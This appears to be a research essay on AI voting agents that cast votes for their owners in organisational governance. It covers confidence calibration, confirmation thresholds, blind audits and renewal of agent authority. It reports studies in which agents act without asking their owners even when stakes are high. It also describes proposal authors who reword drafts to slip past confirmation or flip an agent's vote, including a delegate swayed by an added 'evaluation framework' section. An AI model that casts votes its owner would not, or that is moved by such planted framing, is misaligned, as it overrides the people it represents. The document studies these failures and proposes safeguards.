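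### How well agents know when they are wrong

A model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the votes it rates as 80% certain match the owner's choice. Most research on calibration uses factual questions. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test on personal views. It built digital twins of 88 paid survey respondents. Each twin learned from its owner's background and answers to three surveys, then predicted the owner's answers to 43 more questions on subjects such as immigration, crime and politics. The twin answered if the model gave its prediction a probability above 75%, and otherwise left the question to its owner.

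The twins answered 51.1% of the questions and held back their predictions on the rest. On a seven-point scale, their answers were off by 0.97 points on average, compared with 1.22 for all predictions, so the predictions they held back must have been off by about 1.48. The twins were clearly more accurate when they were confident, but their confident answers were still off by nearly a point, and the averages don't show how often a twin predicted the wrong side of an issue for its owner. If a voting agent asked for confirmation as often as the twins held back, the voter would get 98 requests a year, well above the best number in the table above.

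Chan and colleagues took their confidence figure from the internal probabilities of GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Many services would instead ask the model how sure it is, which may work less well. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models' confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions was largely independent of whether the answers were correct. Models were also more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as a user's. For some wrong answers, this raised confidence from close to zero to as high as 60%. An agent might therefore judge its vote better if the software presented the vote as somebody else's suggestion, though this would need testing on personal views.

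*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was not very robust to changes in how researchers asked for it, although it was steadier in larger models.

A voting agent also has to predict its owner's views, not just the views of people like her. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that giving a model a person's full profile only marginally improved its predictions about that person. If that holds for voting agents, an agent's confidence may mostly reflect how people in general answer a question, and that confidence will be least reliable for owners with unusual views.

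The rule doesn't catch errors the agent is confident about. The agent with the mistaken profile entry about marketing budgets may put *q* at 0.99 even though its vote is certain to be wrong. With *L* = 100, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8, which is less than the cost of looking, so the agent doesn't ask. It would ask only if her loss from a wrong vote were more than 250.

An operator can correct general overconfidence by comparing agents' past confidence with how often they matched their owners' choices. If votes given 95% confidence match only 80% of the time, the software should use 0.80 instead of 0.95. For a vote with *L* = 20, the agent would then ask its owner, because 0.80 is below the cutoff of 0.875. But the comparison requires owners' own answers, including on questions where the agent's confidence was high enough that it didn't ask. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay,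 Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects suitable data. People vote on a policy first, then see where a model placed them after a 45-minute interview, and can click "Disagree with prediction?" The system also records the model's confidence in each prediction.

### Whether agents ask when they should

A model may judge its own uncertainty well and still not act on that judgment. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models either answer hard questions or abstain, and told them how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. The models kept answering almost every question even as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

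Wang and colleagues then had ordinary software use each model's stated confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. On a very hard exam with high penalties, all ten models scored better. GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on an adjusted scale. Still, every model would have done better by abstaining on every question, which scores zero. Software can apply a threshold correctly, but the results still depend on how accurate the models' stated confidence is.

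*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as agents acting for a user. Each model was given the phone history of a fictional person and 130 vague tasks, such as booking "my usual restaurant". The history revealed the restaurant, but only the user, played by another model, knew the size of the party. The best agent asked for 44% of the details that only the user could supply, and the worst asked for 11%. Between 60% and 77% of what the agents asked for was necessary. With an added step for clarifying questions, agents got more of the missing details but also asked more needless questions.

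*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared pairs of tasks that differed in one feature. Raising the stakes reduced how often models acted without asking by 0 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model. Making the action irreversible, as a vote is once the count closes, reduced it by 17 to 63 points. But all ten models asked less often when they had to do a task than when they only judged a proposed action, and one model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but an operator shouldn't assume that an agent that is careful when judging a proposed vote will be careful when casting one.

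Models did much better with written rules. If a policy stated when to ask, the three models that Pochampally tested followed it 97–100% of the time. Wang and colleagues' models, by contrast, were given a penalty and had to work out when to abstain. An instruction such as "ask before any vote to spend more than $50,000" should therefore work better than "ask before important votes".

Pochampally answered the agents' questions with a plain "yes". The agent then acted 97.5% of the time when the question was simply whether to go ahead, but only a third of the time when it was about timing. A voting agent should also let the person choose "for", "against" or "abstain" rather than ask "Shall I go ahead?"

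### If the owner doesn't answer

Every confirmation rule needs a fallback for members who don't reply. The agent can cast its own vote or abstain, or the organisation can delay the count. Suppose 1,000 members all have agents, and after considering a question, 520 would choose A and 480 would choose B. On each side, 90% of members have an agent that would vote the same way they would. The agents ask everyone to confirm, and a quarter of A's supporters reply, compared with half of B's, perhaps because B has a better campaign. Waiting another week would raise those shares to 50% for A and 60% for B.

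| What the agents do | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without asking | 516 | 484 | A by 32 |
| Ask, then vote for silent owners | 505 | 495 | A by 10 |
| The same, but with errors only among A's supporters | 481 | 519 | B by 38 |
| Ask, then abstain for silent owners | 130 | 240 | B by 110 |
| Ask, wait another week, then abstain | 260 | 288 | B by 28 |

Casting the agent's own vote when members don't reply keeps those members in the count, but leaves power with whoever built the agents. In this example, it gives the right winner as long as the agents' errors fall on both sides. Abstention leaves the decision to the members who reply, who may be those who care most or just those with free time that week. If the organisation also requires 400 votes for or against, abstention leaves only 370 and the vote fails, so opponents of a proposal could win by ignoring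 the request.

An individual owner usually loses influence when her agent abstains. Suppose the voter answers 30 of her 40 requests. Her agent would get about 7 of the other 10 right and 3 wrong. If it abstains on all 10, she avoids the 3 wrong votes but loses the 7 right ones. On yes-or-no questions, she is better off letting the agent vote whenever it is right more than half the time.

She may feel differently about a wrong vote in her name than about a missing one. If a wrong vote bothers her λ times as much as a right one pleases her, she should prefer abstention when

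*q* < λ / (1 + λ)

Wang and colleagues use the same cutoff to decide whether a model should answer a question. If she minds a wrong vote three times as much as she values a right one, the cutoff is 75%. Her agent is right about 70% of the time on those 10 votes, so abstention is the better fallback for them.

A person who doesn't answer a confirmation request can also be abstaining deliberately. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) points out that people often have legitimate reasons to abstain and that abstaining can send a powerful message. If an agent votes for them, that message is lost. Yet the same paper reports that AI representation works better for people who abstain than for arbitrary voters, which supports letting agents vote on their behalf. An "abstain" button would resolve part of this conflict, because the agent could respect a deliberate abstention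 and still vote for someone who never saw the request.

A delay gives slow members time, but favours anyone who benefits from leaving things as they are. It also lengthens processes that are often already slow. At House of Stake, the body through which token holders govern the blockchain network NEAR, a proposal can take more than 30 days from submission to execution. This frustrates proposers and voters, so House of Stake is testing a faster route. If silence extended the count automatically, a proposal's opponents could stall it by staying silent. A single extension of fixed length would limit this, but some owners will still be silent when it ends, and the organisation will then have to choose between counting their agents' votes and recording them as abstaining.

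Event Horizon's offer to abstain on contentious votes was a version of the abstention fallback that skipped the step of asking owners first.

### Buterin's and NEAR's plans

In February 2026, Buterin proposed that personal agents handle routine votes and refer important questions to their owners. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, he described working thresholds for confirmation in other tasks. His own software lets an AI read his messages and write to him, but requires his confirmation before it sends anything to anyone else. He considers it reasonable to let agents that control a cryptocurrency wallet make up to $100 a day in transactions without confirmation.

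A spending limit is easy to apply because the amount at risk is known, but the stakes of a vote are harder to measure. A $1 million grant may cost each member very little, while a change to the voting rules that costs nothing could matter for years.

Buterin wants both the human and the model to agree to risky actions, since he hopes they fail in different ways. He would add friction or a delay when a person insists against the model's advice. This is sensible protection against fraud but suits voting badly. An owner who disagrees with her agent about a payment may be falling for a scam, but she is usually the authority on how she wants to vote. The agent could warn her about a fact she has missed, but it shouldn't be able to delay her override until the count has closed.

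NEAR planned to hand authority to AI in stages rather than vote by vote. Under NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap*, AI would first assess proposals, then vote as a delegate, and finally manage the membership of groups. The delegate, due in early 2026, would be a single shared agent that members could later copy and personalise. Members could follow its votes and rate them afterwards, but the roadmap doesn't include a step for confirming a particular vote beforehand. One commenter wanted a different safeguard, a cap on the agent's voting power.

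The foundation released an early version of the assessment tool, but House of Stake's plan for April to December 2026 doesn't mention AI delegates. Its members may not be keen on delegates of any kind. Only 139 of the 425 addresses that had locked tokens to vote had assigned their voting power to someone else.

### Who sets the threshold, and who can get around it

In Lavi's model, owners decide how much freedom to give their agents, but in practice many would probably keep the operator's default. Chan and colleagues chose their 75% threshold themselves, after testing which value kept answers accurate while letting the twins answer enough questions to be useful. A company might choose a different threshold, because an agent that rarely interrupts is more pleasant to use. It could also change the threshold by accident. Pochampally found that presenting the same decision to a model in different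 but equivalent ways changed how often it acted by up to 52.5 points.

A proposal's author may have more reason than anyone to keep agents from asking for confirmation. An author who expects agents to vote yes could call a new payment a "routine renewal", put the amount in an attachment, or split a $90,000 grant into nine grants of $10,000 to stay below a $25,000 threshold. The author could also copy the language of earlier proposals that members supported, which could make agents more confident.

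NEAR's roadmap would make this easier, because proposal authors could test their drafts against the criteria the delegate would use to vote. This is meant to help them write clearer proposals, but an author could also keep rewording a draft until it passed. Wording can change an agent's vote. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* also describes an agent that its author, a political scientist, built to imitate ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. The agent opposed a proposal that Disney report on its diversity programmes, but supported it after he added a section called an "evaluation framework", which stated that major investors backed such ideas.

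Some of these tricks are easy to counter. Software can read the amount and the recipient from the transaction itself. It can also add up payments to the same recipient over several months, as Buterin's daily limit adds up small transfers. And it can run the agent on several rewordings of a proposal and consult the owner if the vote changes. The political scientist suggests a similar alert.

Members could also be allowed to flag a proposal as important, which would require every agent to ask its owner before voting. This would stop a proposal's author from avoiding confirmation by disguising a major change, but opponents could also use it to change the result. In the example with 1,000 members, A wins by 32 if the agents don't ask. If B's supporters can force a request and owners who don't reply are counted as abstaining, B wins by 110. If the agents' own votes count when owners don't reply,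 forcing the request only cuts A's lead to 10.

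## Auditing a random sample of agents' votes

An agent won't ask its owner to confirm a vote it is confident about, even if the vote is a mistake. A random audit can find such mistakes because it selects votes regardless of how sure the agent was. One owner can check enough votes to identify a very poor agent, but too few to tell a good agent from an excellent one. An operator that pools a few checks each from thousands of owners can measure the average error rate accurately, as long as the owners who answer resemble those who don't.

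### Why draw votes at random

In the earlier example of a confirmation threshold, the agent asked the voter about the 40 most doubtful of its 200 votes, and 12 of those were wrong. The other 8 wrong votes were among the 160 it cast without asking. If she checks 20 of those 160 at random, she has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the 8. Finding one can help her correct others, since a single line in her profile may have caused several errors.

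An owner could choose for herself which votes to check, but people may not be good at guessing where an agent goes wrong. In a survey reported in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, respondents predicted how five experiments would change people's answers and their digital twins' answers. The predictions were consistently more accurate for people. These results are averages across many twins, so an owner who knows her own agent may do better, but a random sample doesn't depend on her guess.

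### How a blind audit works

1. The agent votes, and the system records the vote without showing it to the owner.
2. The system draws questions at random. It does this after the agent has voted, so nobody can take extra care over the questions that will be checked.
3. The owner reads each sampled proposal and votes on it.
4. Software compares the two votes.
5. If they differ, the system shows her the agent's vote and reasons, and asks which vote should stand. It also shows her the part of her profile behind the agent's choice, so that she can correct it.

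The operator should record her answers at both step 3 and step 5, because the first may be hasty and the agent's reasons may have swayed the second. Even if the override window has closed, the check measures the agent's accuracy and may help her find a fault in the profile.

Hiding the agent's vote should also make her check more thorough. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), pairs of people searched images one after the other for rare targets. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors. Those who couldn't see the marks showed no sign of reduced effort. However, second inspectors raised fewer false alarms when they could see the marks.

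Georgia's election officials took a similar precaution in December 2022. They worried that publishing the machine totals before a hand count would give auditors a "number to hit". According to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Audit Information*, they instead published a hash, a short code calculated from the file of totals. Anyone could later recalculate the code to confirm that the file hadn't changed. A voting service could publish a hash of each agent's vote before the draw. It would have to add secret random data to each vote before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matched.

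### How many checks one owner needs

If an agent is wrong with probability *p* on each vote, the chance that *n* random checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When that chance is 5% or less, an audit that finds no errors gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*. The times below assume four and a half minutes per check, as in the earlier example.

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed, all without an error | Time |
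|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.2 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 4.4 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 22 hours |

The voter's agent casts only 200 votes a year, so she would need about a year and a half of votes to complete 299 checks. If she only wants to know about this year's votes, she would still have to check 155 of the 200 to rule out two or more errors.

Short audits are easy to pass. An agent that casts the wrong vote 10% of the time has a 35% chance of showing no errors in a random sample of ten votes.

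Suppose she does 20 checks and finds 2 errors. Her best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. At those rates, her agent could be casting 2 to 63 wrong votes a year. The audit is still useful to her because it takes an hour and a half and, if all 20 checks fall within the override window, lets her correct 2 wrong votes, compared with 1.2 a year in the illustrative correction chain.

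### Pooling checks from many owners

If 10,000 owners each check five of their agent's votes, the operator has 50,000 checks, enough to estimate an average error rate of 10% to within about 0.3 percentage points. But five checks are too few to judge any single agent reliably. An agent that is wrong 30% of the time would pass all five about one time in six.

Errors may also cluster in certain agents. If one agent in ten were always wrong and the rest never were, the average error rate would still be 10%. The margin of error would double to about 0.6 points, which is still small, but nobody could tell from the average that 1,000 owners had useless agents. An operator should therefore also look for groups of owners with high error rates. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) does a similar check on survey respondents, grouping them by characteristics such as race and comparing each group's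 AI-generated votes with its reported votes.

Clustering by question is more dangerous. Suppose every agent gets the same 10% of questions wrong, perhaps because the wording is misleading. If every owner checks the same five questions, there is a 59% chance that the operator will find no errors in 50,000 checks. Each owner should therefore get a separate random sample of questions. With 200 questions, each would then get about 250 checks, enough to expose any that misled most agents.

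### Owners who don't take part

A large sample can still be biased if the owners who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose the operator invites 10,000 owners and only 3,000 reply, reporting that their agents' votes were wrong 6% of the time on average. These owners may also be the ones who keep their profiles up to date. If the other 7,000 owners' agents are wrong 12% of the time, the average for all 10,000 is 10.2%, and more replies from the same kind of owner wouldn't reveal it.

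The operator could pick a few hundred of the owners who did not respond at random, pay them to answer, and compare their results with the first group's. It should never count an unanswered check as a match. Owners may also skip questions they find hard, so the form needs a "no view" option, and the operator can report those answers separately.

### Comparing errors with overrides

A blind audit can help show whether owners rarely override votes because they are satisfied or because they aren't paying attention. Suppose 10,000 owners have agents that cast 2 million votes a year, and the owners override 12,000 of those votes (0.6%).

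| Error rate in the blind audit | Wrong votes a year | Most that overrides could have corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 14,000 | 86% |
| 10% | 200,000 | 6% |

The override rate is the same in both rows. In the first, owners had few errors to correct and may have corrected most of them. In the second, they left at least 94% of the errors uncorrected. In both rows, owners may have corrected fewer errors than the override rate suggests, because some overrides may have replaced correct votes. The operator should exclude audited votes from the override count, since the audit itself prompts corrections.

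The comparison can't distinguish owners who never looked from owners who looked and missed the error. To tell them apart, the operator also needs to know which notices the owners opened.

### What election audits can and can't check

Many US states already check election results by random sampling. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count and keep enlarging the sample until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. *SOBA* (2011), which proposes a version that protects ballot secrecy, defines the risk limit as the maximum chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong result. With a 5% limit, an audit would correct a wrong result at least 95% of the time.

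Texas began its first statewide random-sample audit in November 2026. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to generate the random selection (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). A random sample can give strong evidence about a clear result, and the dice make it hard for officials to choose ballots that suit them. One critic still objected that "a dice roll is not an audit" and demanded a full hand count.

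Closer races require larger samples. At a 1% risk limit, one method in *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) starts with a sample of about 10 divided by the margin. That is about 83 ballots for a 12-point lead like the one in the Texas Senate race, and about 3,300 for a lead of 0.3 points. Methods differ greatly in how many ballots they require. Georgia's 2020 presidential race also had a margin of 0.3 points, and officials had to count just over 5 million ballots by hand, according to VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020).

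Machine counts are usually accurate when audited. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) describes a check of more than a million ballots across 20 contests. But the 99.98% match is between two readings of the same paper ballots, which may not record what the voters wanted.

Stark (2024), in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, argues that Georgia's 2020 audit couldn't show that the right candidate won, though he found no evidence that the wrong one did. Most voters there had used machines that print a ballot from choices made on a screen, and no audit can show whether the machine printed those choices correctly. Only the voter can check, and Stark cites research finding that few do and that those who do rarely notice and report errors. The audit's totals for one county also left out at least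 11 batches with more than 3,900 votes.

An agent can misread its owner, so its vote, like a printed ballot, may not match what the voter wanted. An organisation could therefore count every agent's vote correctly and still get the wrong result. A blind audit checks for this error by asking the owners, whereas an election audit has to assume that the ballots match what voters wanted.

Such an audit could also test whether agents' errors changed a particular result. In the earlier example, where agents made mistakes only with A's supporters, B won by 2,080 of 100,000 votes. Errors could account for that win if, on balance, they moved more than 1.04% of the votes to B. A random sample of 2,000 voters would find about 41 such errors, roughly twice the 21 expected if the vote would have been tied without them. But voters, unlike ballot papers, can decline to take part. If even 10% of the sample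 didn't reply, the 200 missing answers would far outnumber the 41 errors.

### Rare errors and planted tests

People searching for something rare often miss it when it appears. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. It gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

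The owner of an accurate agent faces a problem similar to that of someone looking for knives in X-ray images, although the tasks differ. If her agent improves from 90% to 99% accuracy, wrong votes become ten times rarer and she may miss a larger share of them. A blind audit avoids this, because she answers the question herself instead of looking for an error.

Many airports add images of fake weapons to real X-rays so that screeners see threats more often. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this also gives screeners feedback and lets airports measure screeners' performance.

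Planting more targets doesn't always make people better at telling targets from harmless items. Chen and Howe asked volunteers to look for targets that appeared in 4% of images, then planted enough extra targets to raise the share to 44%. They compared this with having two people check every image. In the more realistic of two experiments, volunteers who saw planted targets found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in accuracy. But other studies cited in the paper found that short bursts of frequent targets made cell examiners and baggage screeners more accurate.

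With more false alarms, the voter would override more of her agent's correct votes, and nine out of ten of its votes are correct. Raising the share of wrong votes in her notices to 44% would also take about 121 planted notices a year. Fewer planted notices could still be used to measure what share of errors she catches, which a blind audit can't measure.

### Would planted wrong votes be acceptable?

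A fake weapon used to test airport screeners never boards the plane, but a wrong vote planted to test a voter would count if nobody caught it. The operator would have deliberately voted against her wishes to check her attention. If an operator planted ten such votes a year and the voter corrected 6% of them, more than nine would stand.

Even if the operator promises to restore the right votes before the count, it may fail to do so. In 2021, New York City's election board forgot to remove 135,000 test ballots before counting votes in the mayoral primary. Connecticut Public's *The 'Human Error' That's Snarling The New York City Mayor's Race* (2021) reports that the board had to withdraw its first ranked-choice results.

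A false notice would be less harmful, since the agent would still vote correctly. But it could change the voter's mind, as altered answers did for some participants in the Swedish experiment. An operator would need her consent in advance and would have to tell her the truth as soon as she responded.

Practice questions on past or invented proposals carry the least risk, especially if they are kept outside the system that casts votes. People would probably pay more attention to a labelled test than to an ordinary notice, so their scores would overstate how many errors they normally catch. That bias is acceptable because practice questions keep false votes out of a real ballot.

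### Who audits and who sees the answers

An operator that audits its own agents has an interest in a good result. Colorado's election audits guard against a similar conflict by using bipartisan boards. Gigafact's *Are Colorado election audits run solely by Democrats?* (2026) explains that each board has one Democrat and one Republican, nominated by their local parties. For voting agents, an outside auditor could draw the questions and publish the results. The auditor would also need to check that the owners are real people, because someone running a hundred fake accounts could make every answer match.

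The owners' answers are sensitive. On a yes-or-no question, deleting an owner's answer and keeping only the word "mismatch" doesn't protect her. If her agent's "yes" is public, the auditor can tell from the mismatch that she would have voted no.

Her own device could compare the votes and add some noise before sending the result. Suppose it reports the truth 80% of the time and the opposite 20% of the time. If agents are really wrong 10% of the time, 26% of the reports will indicate a mismatch:

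0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%

The auditor can work backwards from 26% to the true rate of 10%, but can't be sure what any one owner answered. For 50,000 checks, this method raises the margin of error from about 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. It protects owners only during the audit. If an owner then overrides her agent in an organisation that publishes votes, everyone can see her choice.

### What an audit should trigger

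When a check finds an error, the owner should be able to correct the vote while it is still open. The system should then look for other votes that relied on the same part of her profile. For example, if she turns out to dislike only paid advertising, the system can show her every open vote in which her agent opposed a marketing budget.

If many owners find the same error when checking their agents' votes on one proposal, the operator should warn everyone whose agent voted that way and give them time to respond. The warning can describe the misleading wording without revealing who reported it.

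One mistake is not enough evidence to suspend an agent. Suppose an operator suspends any agent that gets 5 or more of 20 checks wrong. This rule would suspend 76% of agents with a 30% error rate, but also about 4.3% of agents with a 10% error rate. Requiring a second failure on 20 new checks would lower the 4.3% to about 0.19%, but the rule would then suspend only 58% of agents with a 30% error rate.

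A suspended agent could still advise its owner or ask for approval. But if the owner never replies, suspension has the same drawback as the abstention fallback, so it makes the most sense for agents that are wrong about half the time or for owners who especially mind wrong votes.

The operator could also audit an agent before it casts any default votes. Gudiño-Rosero argues that an agent has to represent a citizen accurately enough before it can extend her participation. The operator could test a new agent on past questions, but the pass mark should allow some mistakes. If passing required 29 checks without an error, even an agent that is right 95% of the time would fail more than three times in four.

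## Renewing the agent's authority at fixed intervals

An agent that represents its owner well today may represent her badly in two years, because her views, the questions being voted on and the software can all change. A periodic review sets a date for checking whether the agent still represents her well. In the strict version, the agent also loses its authority to vote unless she renews it. Evidence from subscriptions, pensions and union funds suggests reviewing an agent every few months but ending its authority only after the owner has failed to respond for much longer, since people who don't renew an agent may still want it.

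### Reminders and expiry

An owner can be reminded at fixed intervals that her agent is still voting for her and that she can stop it. If she doesn't respond, the agent keeps voting. An expiry date instead ends the agent's authority unless she renews it. US rules normally make a shareholder's proxy expire after one annual meeting, but ExxonMobil's programme replaces that expiry with a yearly reminder.

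A reminder still leaves renewal as the default, because an owner who ignores it keeps the agent, just as she keeps a wrong vote by ignoring a notice about it. If her agent already sends 200 notices a year, she may not realise that the reminder is about the agent's authority rather than another vote.

An expiry date works only if the agent's votes stop when it passes. Event Horizon's loan ran at least six months past its term because ending it required someone to move the tokens back. A voting service can avoid this by having the vote-counting software reject any vote cast after an agent's authority expires.

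### How often to review

Suppose the agent matches the voter's choice 90% of the time just after a review. Its match rate then falls by one percentage point a month until the next review restores it. If *r* is the monthly fall in points and *T* is the number of months between reviews, then

average loss = *r* × *T* / 2

With yearly reviews, the match rate falls from 90% to 78% over the year, an average loss of 6 points. That means 12 wrong votes out of 200, on top of the usual 20. The table is based on reviews that take 30 minutes each.

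| Time between reviews | Average loss | Extra wrong votes a year | Time spent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 points | 12 | 30 minutes |
| 6 months | 3 points | 6 | 1 hour |
| 3 months | 1.5 points | 3 | 2 hours |
| 1 month | 0.5 points | 1 | 6 hours |

A voter who moves from yearly to half-yearly reviews spends 5 more minutes for each wrong vote she avoids. Moving from half-yearly to quarterly takes 20 minutes per wrong vote avoided, and moving from quarterly to monthly takes 2 hours. Searching through notices takes her about 45 minutes per correction, so moving to quarterly reviews is a better use of her time than searching, and moving to monthly reviews is a worse one.

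If a review takes *c* minutes and she would spend up to *w* minutes to avoid one wrong vote, the best interval in months is

*T* = √(12*c* / (*r* × *w*))

With *c* = 30, *w* = 45 and *r* = 1, the best interval is about 2.8 months. If the match rate fell a quarter as fast, the best interval would double to about 5.7 months.

These figures assume that she completes every review. If she misses half of the quarterly reviews at random and the agent keeps voting anyway, the average time since her last review rises from 1.5 months to 4.5, and the number of extra wrong votes rises from 3 a year to 9. She would do better with two reviews a year if she completed both.

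### How fast an agent goes out of date

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a voting agent's match rate falls, and one point a month may be too fast for long-held opinions. Survey research suggests that people's answers fluctuate more than they drift. The political scientist Philip Converse compared Americans' answers to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On most issues, the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 ones about as well as the 1958 answers did. If opinions had moved steadily, the 1958 answers should have predicted better.

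Fluctuating answers lower an agent's match rate from the first day, and more frequent reviews can't fix that. A review could even make the profile worse if it records a passing mood.

Some opinions shift quickly, as Coalition voters' preferences in Victoria did when the Coalition recommended One Nation. Changes like this follow events, so a review on a fixed date would catch them early only by chance.

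Replacing an agent's model can immediately change how it votes. Suppose the operator replaces the model one month after a yearly review and the match rate drops by 5 points. The agent would cast about 9 extra wrong votes before the next review. A model that makes fewer errors overall can still make new ones. For example, wrong votes could fall from 20 to 16, but the old model might have got 6 of those 16 right.

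The operator can check for this by running the new model on questions the owner has already answered in blind audits, which takes little of her time. If the new model matches fewer of her answers than the previous one did, the operator can schedule her review earlier.

### When a subscription stops renewing itself

Banks regularly replace payment cards, and a subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details to keep a subscription. For that month, doing nothing ends the subscription instead of continuing it. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used these replacements in *Selling Subscriptions* to study ten large US subscription services. The services lost an average of 8% of their original subscribers a month around a card replacement, compared with 2% in other months.

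Einav and colleagues can't separate inattention from the effort of cancelling in their data, but they think inattention probably matters more. If inattention explains everything, subscribers made an active decision in 18% of months on average, and in 4.5% at the service with the least attentive customers. At the average rate, about 9% of subscribers would go a whole year without reconsidering, compared with about 58% at the lowest rate. They estimate that requiring a choice every six months would remove about 45% of the extra revenue that services earn from inattention.

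Automatic renewal also affects who signs up. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, offered 1.4 million readers of a European newspaper a trial subscription that was randomly set either to renew automatically or to end by itself. During the trial period, 35% fewer readers took out a subscription when the offer renewed automatically. Automatic renewal produced 20–38% more subscribers just after the trial, but fewer after a year. Many of the subscribers it kept hardly used the newspaper.

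Miller and colleagues estimate that about half of readers were prone to inertia. In any month, these readers had an 81–85% chance of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer wanted. But 83–92% of them foresaw this, and many avoided the subscription offer.

A voting service might therefore attract more users if agents' authority expired, but it wouldn't learn this by looking only at people who had signed up. The newspaper ended up with fewer subscribers overall under automatic renewal, even though the share of trial readers who went on to pay for at least a month was 13 times as high. People may be less wary of a voting agent, though, because a forgotten subscription costs money every month and a forgotten agent usually doesn't.

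### A choice that nearly everyone made

Requiring people to choose can get an answer from nearly all of them. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a large US financial company that gave new employees 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Only 5% failed to return it, although there was no penalty for failing to do so. The form came in a packet with others that the law required, and the personnel department followed up with people who forgot.

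In November 1997 the company replaced the form with a telephone line that employees could call at any time to join. Three months after being hired, 41% of the employees who had to call had joined, compared with 69% of those who had received the form. The group that had to call took 30 months to reach 69%.

The deadline doesn't seem to have made people careless. Employees who had to decide in their first month chose savings rates similar to those others had reached after 30 months, and their choices were slightly less erratic.

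In Carroll and colleagues' model, a required choice works best when people tend to procrastinate and want very different things, as many voters do. A default works better when people know too little to choose well. An owner may be in this position if she has no idea how accurately her agent votes, so a review has to include that information.

### Ballots on union political funds

For many years, a British union's authority to spend money from its political fund ended after ten years unless its members voted to renew it. Each member chose separately whether to contribute to the fund.

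Union members nearly always voted to keep their political funds. The Certification Officer's report for 2004–05 lists 14 such ballots, and every union kept its fund, with 67–96% of voters in favour. Turnout was only 18–49%, so those who voted to keep the fund made up between 13% and 39% of each union's members. In 2015–16, three more unions kept their funds with over 91% in favour, according to the Certification Officer's *Political Funds*. Each report also records one union that let its authority lapse without a ballot.

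Members may have been content with the funds. But opponents could already opt out of paying, which gave them less reason to vote against the funds.

Parliament abolished the ballots from February 18, 2026. The Certification Officer (2026) reports that the Public and Commercial Services Union held the only ballot in the final year, in November 2025. Two other unions no longer needed theirs because their ten years ended after the change. Funds now continue indefinitely unless a union closes them, according to the law firm Thompsons Solicitors. Under the *Employment Rights Act 2025*, unions instead send members a notice every ten years about their right to opt out.

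Members who don't vote in a collective ballot aren't removed. At UNISON, one of the largest unions, 80% of members didn't vote in the 2004–05 round but stayed in the fund. If each had needed to renew individually, most might have dropped out. In evidence to the UK Parliament on a plan that included renewal every five years, the union witness Tony Dale expected his union's fund to shrink to 5–10% of its size. He thought writing to every member could then use up a whole year's fund. Dale opposed the plan, and the rules that took effect in 2018 had no five-year renewal, so nobody tested his forecast.

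An organisation could hold similar ballots on whether agents may keep voting at all, and count only votes that members cast themselves. The result wouldn't show whether a particular agent still voted the way its owner would.

### Who drops out when authority lapses

When an agent's authority expires, the least attentive owners lose their votes, though they may have as much at stake as anyone else. Einav and colleagues found that when cards were replaced, subscriptions fell more sharply among people who had used their cards to borrow cash, which is expensive and suggests less financial knowledge. About 20% of all accounts that stopped paying for at least two months later resumed. Some of those people probably never meant to leave, though others may have changed their minds.

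Suppose 10,000 people have agents, and 9,000 want to keep them while 1,000 want to stop. If they only received reminders, about 140 of the 1,000 would still have an unwanted agent after a year, at the 85% monthly inertia that Miller and colleagues estimated. If the agents' authority expired instead, and only 5% of the 9,000 failed to renew, as at the company Carroll and colleagues studied, 450 people would lose an agent they wanted. If half failed to renew, 4,500 people would.

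By this count, expiry does less harm only if fewer than about 1.6% of satisfied owners forget to renew. But the count leaves out outdated agents. At a loss of one percentage point a month, an unreviewed agent's match rate falls from 90% to 50% in 40 months, no better than a coin flip on yes-or-no questions. If an owner minds a wrong vote three times as much as she values a right one, she should prefer abstention once the rate drops below 75%, which takes 15 months. With quarterly reviews and expiry after 15 months without a response, she would have five chances to renew.

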